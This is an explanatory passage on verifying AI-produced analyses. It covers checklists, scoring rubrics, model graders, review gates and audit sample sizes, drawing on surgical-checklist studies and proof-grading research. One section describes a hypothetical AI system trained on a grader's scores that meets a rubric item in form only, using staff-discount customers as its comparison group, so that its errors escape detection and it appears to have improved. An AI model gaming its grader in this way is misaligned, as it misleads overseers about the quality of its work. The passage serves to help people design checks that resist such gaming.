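9. Keep a dated version of the key and score all earlier work again after every correction. Otherwise an apparent improvement from one month to the next may come entirely from the repairs.

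## Checklists and scoring rubrics

Of the 960 analyses that pass the company's automatic checks, 60 are wrong, mostly because the AI system chose a method that doesn't suit the question. No answer key covers that choice. But an expert can write a checklist in advance of what a sound analysis must include, and someone who couldn't have chosen the method can then look for those things. Checklists turn a judgement into questions that a non-expert can answer, such as whether a surgical team counted its sponges before the patient left the room. The answers show that somebody took each step and reported it, but not that they did it well.

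A process checklist reminds people of steps while they work, like the one a pilot uses before take-off. A reporting checklist lists what a written account must contain. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score finished work, so it is the closest of the three to a judgment of quality.

The best-known reporting checklist is CONSORT, which many medical journals ask authors to follow when reporting a randomised trial. Its 2025 version has 30 items, including how the researchers generated the random allocation and who knew which patient received which treatment. An editor with no training in statistics can check whether a manuscript contains this information. A badly designed trial can satisfy every item if its authors describe the design honestly, but readers who know more than the editor can then spot the problem.

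The CONSORT checklist for reporting trials helps only if somebody checks the paper against it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues examined 67 trials from five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT, comparing the outcomes in each paper with those the researchers had committed to beforehand. They found that 58 of the trials had discrepancies serious enough to send the journal a letter of correction.

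### The surgical safety checklist

The most disputed evidence about checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, team members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and introduce themselves by name and role. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed patients in eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half, and thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist.

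From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before hospitals introduced the checklist with three months afterwards, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
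|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither study assigned the checklist at random, so other changes over time could have affected both results. The patients also differed a great deal. About 61% of the Ontario patients had outpatient surgery, compared with about 10% in the earlier study. The Ontario death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate in the eight hospitals after they introduced it.

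The surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped to develop the list, replied to the Ontario study in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He argued that the study had too little data to detect a real improvement, because it used only three months of data and included many operations, such as eye surgery, that almost nobody dies from. Urbach and colleagues thought that more than 200,000 operations were plenty. Their estimate of the change in the odds of death ranges from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the study would very probably have detected a halving of deaths but could easily have missed a 10% reduction, which might still matter.

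Urbach and colleagues also suspect that the first study overstated the benefit, because people tend to work more carefully when they know researchers are interested in the result. The original data make this plausible. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and at one hospital teams took all six for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The conversations that the checklist prompts may explain this, or staff may have taken more care during the study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference, but staff without an observer still knew a study was under way.

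Gawande's other objection was that nobody had measured whether Ontario's surgeons used the list. He compared this to a drug trial that doesn't record whether patients took the drug. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but later research gives little reason to trust such figures. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues watched 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital. Nurses often ticked every box before the surgeon had made an incision. The software flagged an empty box as an error, sometimes weeks later, and a manager would then ask the nurse to explain it. The nurses agreed that teams never held the final debriefing, but whenever they showed the researchers the form, the debriefing box was ticked. They could have answered "no", but most did not see that as a real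 option.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared patient records with video of 45 operations in Copenhagen. Teams completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item only if somebody mentioned it aloud at the right time, so the lower figure leaves out checks that staff made silently. However, part of the checklist's purpose is to make staff say these things to one another.

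In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a former surgeon who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, says that the checklist's main purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety. He thinks Ontario required the list without the training and support needed to achieve that. Scotland introduced it over several years with local clinical leaders, and deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. But the list was one part of a national safety programme, so the fall cannot be attributed to the list alone. Two randomised trials, in India and Norway, also found fewer of some types of complication. The Norwegian researchers left out the quarter of operations in which teams had not complied with the list, a likely source of bias according to *Postoperative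 Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

The checklist probably helps teams that use it properly, though by less than the first study suggested. But when the people doing the work also fill in the form, and get into trouble for leaving a box blank, a checker who sees only the fully ticked form has very weak evidence that anyone took the steps.

### The judge's list

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court suggested several questions for judges to consider when assessing expert testimony.

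- Can anyone test the expert's theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- How often does the technique give a wrong answer, and do any standards control its use?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. The Supreme Court did not intend the factors it listed in Daubert v. Merrell Dow as a complete test that an expert must pass item by item.

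Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges and published the results in 2001. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers. But when the researchers asked how they would apply the factors, only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. The judges understood peer review and general acceptance much better.

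Judges could apply the factors they understood by relying on the opinion of other experts, but to use an error rate, they have to do some reasoning themselves. For example, a technique that wrongly matches 1 innocent person in 1,000 will produce about ten false matches in a search through 10,000 innocent people, even though it sounds reliable. The survey shows that someone can have the right list of questions and be unable to evaluate the answers. It is 25 years old and tested judges' explanations, not their rulings, so it does not show how often they admitted bad evidence.

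A proposed Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet them. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. Such a rule needs approval from two committees, then the Judicial Conference, and then the Supreme Court, after which Congress has time to object. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

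Under such a rule, a judge might have to decide whether a program's error rate in the vendor's tests applies to the recording or photograph in the case. Lawyers cannot cross-examine a program, and if no expert testifies about it, the judge would depend heavily on the vendor's own documents.

### A rubric for one analysis

An expert can write the criteria for AI output once and leave the grading to a junior employee or a cheaper model. Suppose a company raised its subscription price in the north but not in the south. The AI system reports that cancellations in the north rose from 4.0 to 6.0 per 100 customers, and concludes that the higher price drove away 2 customers in every 100. Its analysis omits the south, where cancellations rose from 4.1 to 5.9 without a price change. If the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, the price rise accounts for only 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 cancellations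 per 100 customers.

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of customers included and left out, with reasons | 15 | 15 |
| Defines a cancellation and gives the dates covered | 15 | 15 |
| Gives the size of the effect with a range of uncertainty | 20 | 20 |
| Gives cancellation rates before and after for customers whose price did not change | 30 | 0 |
| States a conclusion that agrees with the reported figures | 20 | 20 |
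| Total | 100 | 70 |

If the fourth item on an expert's rubric is a comparison group, a trainee who has never heard of one can still see that it is missing. The trainee does not need to know why it matters, because the expert knew that when writing the rubric.

Suppose a grader applies such rubrics to all 960 remaining analyses at $15 each and treats the comparison as compulsory. If it catches 24 of the 60 wrong analyses and rejects 18 of the 900 sound ones, the company accepts 918, of which 36 (3.9%) are wrong. The company pays $14,400 a month, or $600 for each wrong analysis caught, compared with about $2,860 when a reviewer read everything.

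### How well models apply a rubric

Model graders do fairly well when each criterion concerns something visible in the text. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians helped write criteria for answers in 5,000 medical conversations, such as whether an answer told the user to seek emergency care. GPT-4.1 then decided which criteria each answer met. On criteria that physicians had also judged, it agreed with their judgments more than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas.

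A mathematical proof is harder to grade, because the grader must decide whether each step follows from the previous ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the mark by a certain amount. Experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

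The study measures agreement mainly by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. Two experts using a marking scheme reached 0.76. They gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time.

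Models that had both a reference solution and the marking scheme scored below 0.70, a level that some researchers consider acceptable for automated scoring in education. Without these aids, the best model reached only 0.53. In a closer comparison of four models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed most closely with the experts, at 0.59, and was slightly too strict. The other three scored between 0.20 and 0.45 and gave, on average, 1.4 to 2.2 marks too many out of 7. A company that relied on such a lenient grader would accept a lot of wrong work.

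Having the same model mark the work sixteen times and taking the most common mark helped little. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having a model argue for every possible mark and then judge its own arguments. This raised Gemini-3-Pro-Preview from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B from 0.33 to 0.57, both still short of the experts.

Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, agreed more with the experts without a marking scheme, because they often could not follow the reference solution. A grader with a rubric needs less skill, but still needs some. The four models in the closer comparison are weaker than the strongest models of October 2026, which may grade better. Stronger graders would still need a good marking scheme, and Ospanov and colleagues call writing one without a reference solution an open problem. New research has no reference solution, and neither do most of the company's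 analyses.

### High scores for bad work

The analysis that ignored the south earned 70 points. A sound analysis that compared the two regions but didn't define a cancellation or say which customers it left out would also earn 70. No pass mark can separate the two, because adding up points lets good presentation make up for a fatal error.

An answer can score well on a rubric and still be incomplete. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results in theoretical physics, using 63 problems with several parts each. The models averaged between 80% and 88% on the parts, but solved only 49% to 68% of the problems completely. Of the 133 incomplete answers, 78 failed on a single part. A physicist who wanted to use one of those results might find that it lacked a necessary condition or had the wrong constant factor.

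On another set of 43 problems, GLM-5.2's average score on the parts rose from 59% to 69% when it could use tools, but the number of problems it solved completely fell from 14 to 13. The average rose mainly because the model answered every problem with tools, whereas it had left six unanswered without them. Someone who looked only at the average would have mistaken this for an improvement in the quality of its physics.

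Like an answer key, a rubric can contain mistakes, but an omission is harder to notice because every listed item may be right. The company's rubric has no item about other changes that happened at the same time as the price rise. If the south began a loyalty scheme that month, an analysis comparing the two regions can earn 100 points and still be wrong. Experts leave out such items partly because they would notice the problem without a list, but the trainee applying the rubric will not.

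The omissions matter more once people or AI systems start working towards the score. Suppose the company puts the rubric in the AI system's instructions, or trains the system on the grader's scores. Soon every analysis includes cancellation rates for customers whose price did not change, but in some cases these are customers on a staff discount, who hardly ever cancel. The grader now catches 6 wrong analyses instead of 24, and mistakenly rejects 6 correct ones instead of 18. The system still produces 60 wrong analyses, and the share of wrong ones among those accepted has risen from 3.9% to 5.7%. But the manager sees total rejections drop from 42 to 12 and concludes that the system has improved.

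Hiding the rubric completely would also be a mistake, because a system that has to look up the southern figures may discover its first conclusion was wrong, just as a surgical team that stops to confirm the patient's name may discover it has the wrong patient. The company can check whether the work has really improved by having an expert examine some analyses without the rubric.

### Writing criteria that wording cannot satisfy

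A rubric item is weak if someone can earn its points just by adding a sentence at the end of the work. A better item requires a figure, file or calculation that would be difficult to supply without doing the work.

| Easy to satisfy by wording | Harder to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Uses a suitable comparison group | Shows cancellation rates for both groups in each of the six months before the price change |
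| Discusses other explanations | Lists what else changed for either group during the period, with dates and the record that confirms each one |
| Acknowledges missing data | Recalculates the result on the assumption that every customer with missing data cancelled, and again on the assumption that none did |
| Confirms that the result is robust | Gives the result of every version of the analysis that the system ran, including those that point the other way |
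| Uses a method with a low error rate | Gives the number of errors and the number of cases tested, and describes how those cases differ from this one |

A system can still invent a figure, so the grader should be able to look the figure up in the data or rerun the calculation. The form should also ask the grader to copy the passage or number that satisfies each item before awarding the points. Copying takes longer than ticking a box, but graders will find it much harder to fill in the form before reading the work, the way the nurses in Facey's study filled in theirs before operations.

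Graders need to be able to answer "no" or "cannot tell" without getting into trouble or having to write a long explanation. Otherwise, they will often answer "yes" to avoid an argument with a manager. The person whose work is under review should not fill in the form alone.

If failing an item would make the conclusion unusable, passing it should be a condition for acceptance, and the item should carry no points. There should be few such items, because each one increases the chance of rejecting sound work.

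Before using the rubric, the company can test it by asking an expert to write a wrong analysis that earns full marks. Ending every form with an open question about the most serious problem that no item covers also helps. A weak grader will often leave it blank, but an expert's answers show which criteria to add.

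## Deciding which work must be examined

The company now has 918 analyses that have passed both the automatic checks and the rubric, and 36 of them are wrong. Sending all 918 to the $200 reviewer would cost $183,600 a month and catch about 25 of the 36. Most of that money would be spent on analyses that are right, or that hardly matter if they are wrong. A gate is a rule for deciding which work passes directly and which somebody must examine first.

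### What a review is worth

A review is worth buying when the loss it will prevent, on average, is greater than its price. Let *p* be the chance that an analysis is wrong, *L* the loss if the company acts on a wrong one, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *R* the price of a review. The company should examine the analysis when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *R*

If a review costs $200 and catches 70% of errors, an analysis with a 10% chance of being wrong is worth examining when a mistake would cost more than about $2,860. If the chance of error is 1%, the threshold is about $28,600.

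The reviewer also rejects a fraction *f* of sound analyses, here 5%. If each false rejection costs *F* in delay and repeated work, the right-hand side becomes *R* + *f*(1 − *p*)*F*. With *F* at $1,000, the two thresholds rise to $3,500 and about $35,600. False rejections can be the main cost of reviewing an urgent analysis that is almost certainly right. If *F* is $10,000 and the chance of error is 1%, false rejections cost an average of $495 per review, more than twice the reviewer's fee.

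Suppose 200 of the 918 analyses support decisions such as price changes, and 20 of those are wrong. Each of these errors would cost the company $10,000. The other 718 analyses answer minor questions, and 16 of those are wrong. Each of these errors would cost $1,500.

| Policy | Reviewer's fees | False rejections | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine none | $0 | $0 | $224,000 | $224,000 |
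| Examine the 200 | $40,000 | $9,000 | $84,000 | $133,000 |
| Examine all 918 | $183,600 | $44,100 | $67,200 | $294,900 |

Examining everything costs more than examining nothing, because the company would spend $143,600 to review the minor analyses and prevent only $16,800 of losses. The manager's estimates of those losses will be rough, but rough estimates are enough for this decision. Even if a mistake in a minor analysis cost eight times as much, reviewing all 718 would still cost slightly more than it saved.

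### Harm that cannot be undone

The formula works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the AI system concludes that an old database contains nothing the company needs, and somebody proposes to delete it. If the conclusion is wrong, the deletion will cost the company $50 million. If the chance of error is 1 in 10,000, a $200 review prevents an average loss of $3,500 and is clearly worth doing. If the chance is 1 in a million, the review prevents an average loss of only $35 and isn't worth doing. But at 1,000 analyses a month, a 1 in a million error would occur about once in 83 years, so the company cannot tell from its records which figure is right.

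Relying on an average also makes sense only if later gains can make up for a loss. A bankrupt company has no later gains, and nobody can compensate a patient who has died. It is therefore safer to list the actions that always need examination, whatever the estimated chance of error, and to keep the list short enough for reviewers to take every item seriously. Sometimes the company can make the action reversible, for example by archiving the database for a year before deleting it, which may be easier than becoming more certain of the analysis.

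### Editors, regulators and investors

A journal editor who rejects a manuscript without sending it to referees (a desk rejection) is also using a gate, but one that turns away unexamined work rather than accepting it, as the company's gate does. The editor can decide quickly because referees will still examine a bad paper that gets through, and a good paper that is rejected can be submitted to another journal. The company has no later check, so it needs to be more careful about what it lets through.

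Regulators often sort whole systems into risk classes instead of judging single outputs. Under the EU's AI Act, as summarised in INNOQ's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an EU conformity assessment, or if Annex III lists its use. The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

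The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output too little.

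Article 14 does not specify how many outputs a person must examine or how many errors they must catch. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, it bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, though a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

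Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the provider of a system and the organisation that uses it. The provider can warn overseers about the bias, but their employer decides how many cases they handle per hour. An overseer with thirty seconds per case will probably accept most of the system's outputs, even after a warning.

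Venture capitalists who invest in stages review a firm periodically before paying out more money, and they can stop the funding. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. Investors monitored firms more often in industries with fewer tangible assets and more research spending, where it is harder for an outsider to judge what the money is producing.

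Suppose the battery start-up needs $10 million and its chemistry does not work. An investor who pays everything at once loses $10 million. Another investor pays $1 million first, $3 million if the cells pass a test, and the last $6 million if they pass a second test. If each test exposes the bad chemistry 70% of the time, independently of the other, the average loss is 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.09 × 6, or $2.44 million. If founders who get through the first test always get through the second, the average loss rises only to $3.7 million.

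The company can stage its decisions in the same way. If it tries a new price on one customer in twenty, a wrong analysis may cost $500 instead of $10,000, and the analysis no longer needs a $200 review before the trial. It still needs a review before the company extends the price to everyone else, unless the trial has already settled the question. Staging works only when the early stage can reveal the problem, and a three-week trial will not reveal that customers leave when their annual contracts end.

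### Signals for a gate

The easiest way to estimate how likely an analysis is to be wrong is to look at the type of task. The company might find from its records that 1 in 100 of its simple counts is wrong, but 1 in 8 of its claims about causes. This estimate also doesn't depend on the AI system's assessment of its own work. Somebody who knows the business has to judge whether a decision based on the analysis could be reversed, which affects how much harm a mistake would do but not how likely a mistake is.

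The system can also state how confident it is in each answer. This helps only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Suppose an expert examines 200 old analyses that the system gave with 95% confidence and finds 30 of them wrong. The company should then use a 15% chance of error in the formula, not 5%. For an analysis with $3,000 at stake, a review now prevents an average loss of $315 instead of $105, so it becomes worth buying.

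Well-calibrated confidence doesn't always help a checker choose which work to examine. A system that gave 96% confidence for every one of the 918 analyses would be almost perfectly calibrated, since 882 of them are right, but nobody could use that figure to choose among them. Confidence can also be calibrated on average but not for the questions that matter most. If five in six questions are simple counts and the rest are about causes, a system that is right 99% of the time on counts and 75% of the time on causes is right 95% of the time overall. If it gave 95% confidence for every answer, it would be calibrated on average but overconfident about causes.

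A system can also abstain by saying that it cannot tell. How people score its answers partly determines whether it abstains when it should. If a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, guessing is always worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4, answering is worthwhile only when the system is more than 80% confident.

Running the same model several times on a question can also show which work to examine. If the model attributes the cancellations to the price rise in seven of ten runs but not in the other three, somebody should look at the analysis. Agreement between runs is less informative, because the model can miss the same things every time.

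Finally, a cheaper model can screen the work. Suppose it flags 10 of the 16 wrong minor analyses and 35 of the 702 sound ones. About 22% of the flagged analyses are then wrong, ten times the rate among all minor analyses. Reviewing a flagged analysis would prevent an average loss of $233 and cost about $239, including false rejections. The review is therefore not quite worth buying with $1,500 at stake, but it would be with $3,000 at stake.

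### Screening proofs before experts read them

Mathematicians who receive AI-written proofs of hard problems have the opposite difficulty from the company's, because most of the proofs are wrong. Their screen has to reject wrong proofs without losing the few sound ones. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) limit the share of sound proofs that the screen may reject, for example to 5%, and try to reject as many wrong ones as possible within that limit.

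Their procedure, OSVerify, assumes that judging an objection is easier than finding one. A model looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter, always with the full text in view. It then classifies each objection sixteen times as imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the largest number of "serious" votes that any single objection receives, and the screen rejects proofs with high scores.

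Nie and colleagues compared this with voting, in which the model judges the whole proof sixteen times. They used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker. The table gives the share of wrong proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected when the screen could reject at most 5% of the sound ones.

| Test set | Wrong proofs | Sound proofs | Voting | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 58 | 50 | 38% | 70% |
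| Hard2Verify, AI-written solutions | 163 | 37 | 69% | 85% |
| First Proof, research problems | 59 | 35 | 36% | 58% |

Increasing the number of votes on the whole proof from 16 to 64 did not close the gap. The rejection rate went from 41.4% to 39.7% on the Putnam problems and did not change on First Proof. Extra votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a proof, but they cannot make it detect an error that is too difficult for it.

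If the First Proof figures held elsewhere, screening would save experts considerable reading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI-written proofs are sound. Without a screen, experts would read 50 proofs for every sound one. They would read about 34 with voting and about 23 with OSVerify, but either method would screen out one of the 20 sound proofs.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues mostly chose the rejection threshold using the same proofs they measured performance on. The test sets are also small. With 35 sound proofs, a 5% limit allows only one to be wrongly rejected, so a single proof can change the result a lot.

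Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints. They found mistakes in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions all held after revision. An editor who rejected any paper with a confirmed mistake would have rejected all 11, so a screen for discarding papers needs a strict definition of a serious error.

Even a good screen of this kind would be dangerous as the company's only check. OSVerify lets through 42% of wrong First Proof solutions, but a mathematician still reads those. If the company released whatever passed its screen, any wrong work the screen missed would reach its customers and managers.

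### What a guaranteed threshold guarantees

A threshold that fits past work perfectly may fit new work badly. Conformal methods choose the threshold from past cases in a way that gives a guarantee about future ones. Nie and colleagues used a closely related procedure in a second test on the Putnam problems. They scored 100 sound proofs of other problems and set the threshold so that at most one scored above it and was rejected. If the true rejection rate for sound proofs were 5%, the chance of seeing at most one rejection in 100 would be only 3.7%. Allowing two would raise that chance to 11.8%, above the 10% risk they had decided to accept.

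With this threshold, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and 2 of the 50 sound ones. Voting rejected none. At least two of the 100 sound proofs had received all sixteen votes against them, so even a unanimous vote was not enough to reject a proof.

The guarantee assumes that new proofs come from the same source as the 100 old ones. It limits how many sound proofs the screen rejects but not how many wrong ones it accepts, so voting satisfied it by rejecting nothing.

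Another method adjusts the threshold as results come in, and works even if future cases differ from past ones. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use it to control how cautiously an AI agent acts. The user chooses a target, say harm in 2% of cases. Caution rises by 0.98 of a step after each harmful outcome and falls by 0.02 of a step after each harmless one, so 49 harmless outcomes cancel one harmful one. In the long run, the share of harmful outcomes falls to the target or below, even if an adversary chooses the cases.

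But the guarantee requires that someone observe whether each action did harm, and that sufficient caution lead to a safe action. The company usually learns late, or never, that an analysis was wrong. Sending the analysis to a reviewer isn't completely safe either, because the reviewer misses 30% of errors. And since the guarantee concerns an average, the harmful 2% could include deleting the database.

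### Too few reviewers

The formula holds only if the company can always buy another review for $200. If it can't, it should rank the analyses by the loss that a review would prevent and start at the top. If the company doesn't deliberately choose which analyses to examine, its reviewers will choose for it by skimming.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. The company reached the goal in April 2026. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

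| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310. People reviewed about 211 of them, up from 89, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

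The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. This is weak evidence that the skipped reviews were unnecessary. He and colleagues note that such figures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

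The same thing is happening in public software projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. At their company, He and colleagues found no such increase, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some projects generally allow AI assistance but now require contributors to disclose it and remain accountable for the code.

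*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should drop mandatory human review altogether. It claims that AI agents can find defects as well as human reviewers, and that compulsory human review delays work while only appearing to provide assurance. The formula supports part of this argument, since human review of a routine change that is easy to reverse and rarely wrong may well cost more than it saves. But that doesn't justify ending human review of changes to a payment system, where a mistake costs far more and the reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code.

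### How gates fail

People may misjudge the risk when they decide whether work must be examined. For example, a manager might ask for a rough look at prices, mark it as a minor question, and three weeks later use the result to set prices for the whole country. A mistake in the analysis would then cause a larger loss. The company should assess the risk again whenever somebody uses an analysis for a new purpose.

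The person who sets the risk class may benefit from setting it low. Under the EU's AI Act, providers can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, notes that such providers now face lighter registration duties. They benefit from this even if they have misjudged the risk. In a company, someone other than the manager waiting for the result should set the class.

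Splitting a large task can put every part below the threshold for review. Suppose a pricing decision worth $50,000 arrives as 20 regional analyses, each with $2,500 at stake and a 10% chance of being wrong. Reviewing one region prevents an average loss of $175, less than the review's price, so nobody examines any of them. But if all 20 use the same method, an unsuitable method would make them all wrong, and one review of it would prevent an average loss of $3,500. The gate should add up the losses from analyses that share a method, a data source or a decision.

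Splitting isn't always deliberate, since AI agents often divide work into small tasks anyway. He and colleagues looked for deliberate splitting at their software company, where engineers could have met the target by submitting smaller changes. The median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 lines.

A gate that relies on the system's confidence will miss confident errors. The analysis that left out the south would probably give the same wrong answer in every run, with a narrow range of uncertainty, so changing the confidence threshold won't help. The type of task is a better signal here, since the company can send every claim about causes to a reviewer if enough money depends on it, whatever confidence the system reports.

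A new version of the model, a new product or a different kind of question can destroy calibration and make last year's figures useless, while the stated confidence may look exactly as it did before. After such a change, the company should send more work to reviewers until it has measured the error rates again.

The gate makes the loss of calibration harder to notice. If reviewers see only the analyses with low confidence, the company doesn't learn how often the confident ones are wrong. Errors among the 718 unexamined analyses could rise from 2% to 10% without changing any figure in the reviewers' reports. The company could detect such a rise by also examining a random sample of those analyses.

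## Random audits and how many items to check

After the gate, nobody at the company reads the 718 minor analyses. A random audit, in which an auditor closely examines items drawn by chance, can estimate how many of them are wrong. It can also deter errors if whoever does the work knows about the audit and has something to lose. An audit that only estimates an error rate can stay secret, and its precision depends mostly on how many items the auditor examines. The company has to announce an audit meant to deter errors, but examining a few items may be enough if the penalty is heavy.

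### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor who never makes mistakes checks *n* randomly chosen analyses and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all analyses is wrong, each one drawn is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor rules out every error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes at least 299 analyses, so 299 clean analyses support the claim that fewer than 1% are wrong.

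| Error rate to rule out | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean items, so 100 clean items rule out error rates above roughly 3%. To rule out 1 error in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean analyses, which is two and a half years of output.

The total number of analyses hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Here the sample is 42% of the total (299 of 718), so finding no errors in it would support the slightly stronger claim that at most 5 of the 718 are wrong.

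To claim an error rate below 1%, the auditor must examine 473 analyses in total if one is wrong, and 628 if two are wrong. But the auditor has to choose the sample size beforehand. Suppose the auditor plans to examine 299, finds one wrong, and adds another 174, passing the system if they contain no errors. A system that is wrong exactly 1% of the time then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance. An auditor who keeps extending the sample until the result looks good will eventually pass many systems that should fail.

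### When the auditor makes mistakes

The $200 reviewer catches only 70% of wrong analyses. If 1% of analyses are wrong, the reviewer finds an error in 0.7% of them, so a sample is more likely to come back clean than if the reviewer caught every error. After 299 clean analyses, the company can only claim an error rate below about 1.4%. It needs 427 clean analyses to claim a rate below 1%.

The same reviewer rejects 5% of sound analyses, so a sample of 299 would produce about 15 rejections even if every analysis were right. A sample with no rejections would therefore suggest that the reviewer had not read the analyses. To use the zero-failure rule, the company needs someone to check whether each reported error is real.

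Alternatively, the company can leave the objections unresolved and correct the total. Let *w* be the true share of wrong work, *c* the catch rate and *s* the specificity, the share of sound items that the reviewer passes. The reviewer rejects *cw* of the work rightly and (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*) of it wrongly. Setting the observed rejection rate equal to the sum of the two and solving for *w* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (catch rate + specificity − 1)

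The reviewer read all 1,000 original analyses and rejected 115, or 11.5%. The formula corrects this to (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.065 / 0.65, or 10%, the true rate. Without the correction, this reviewer's rejection rate is higher than the true error rate when the true rate is below 14.3%, because false alarms outnumber missed errors, and lower when the true rate is above 14.3%. If 30% of the analyses were wrong, the reviewer would reject only 24.5%.

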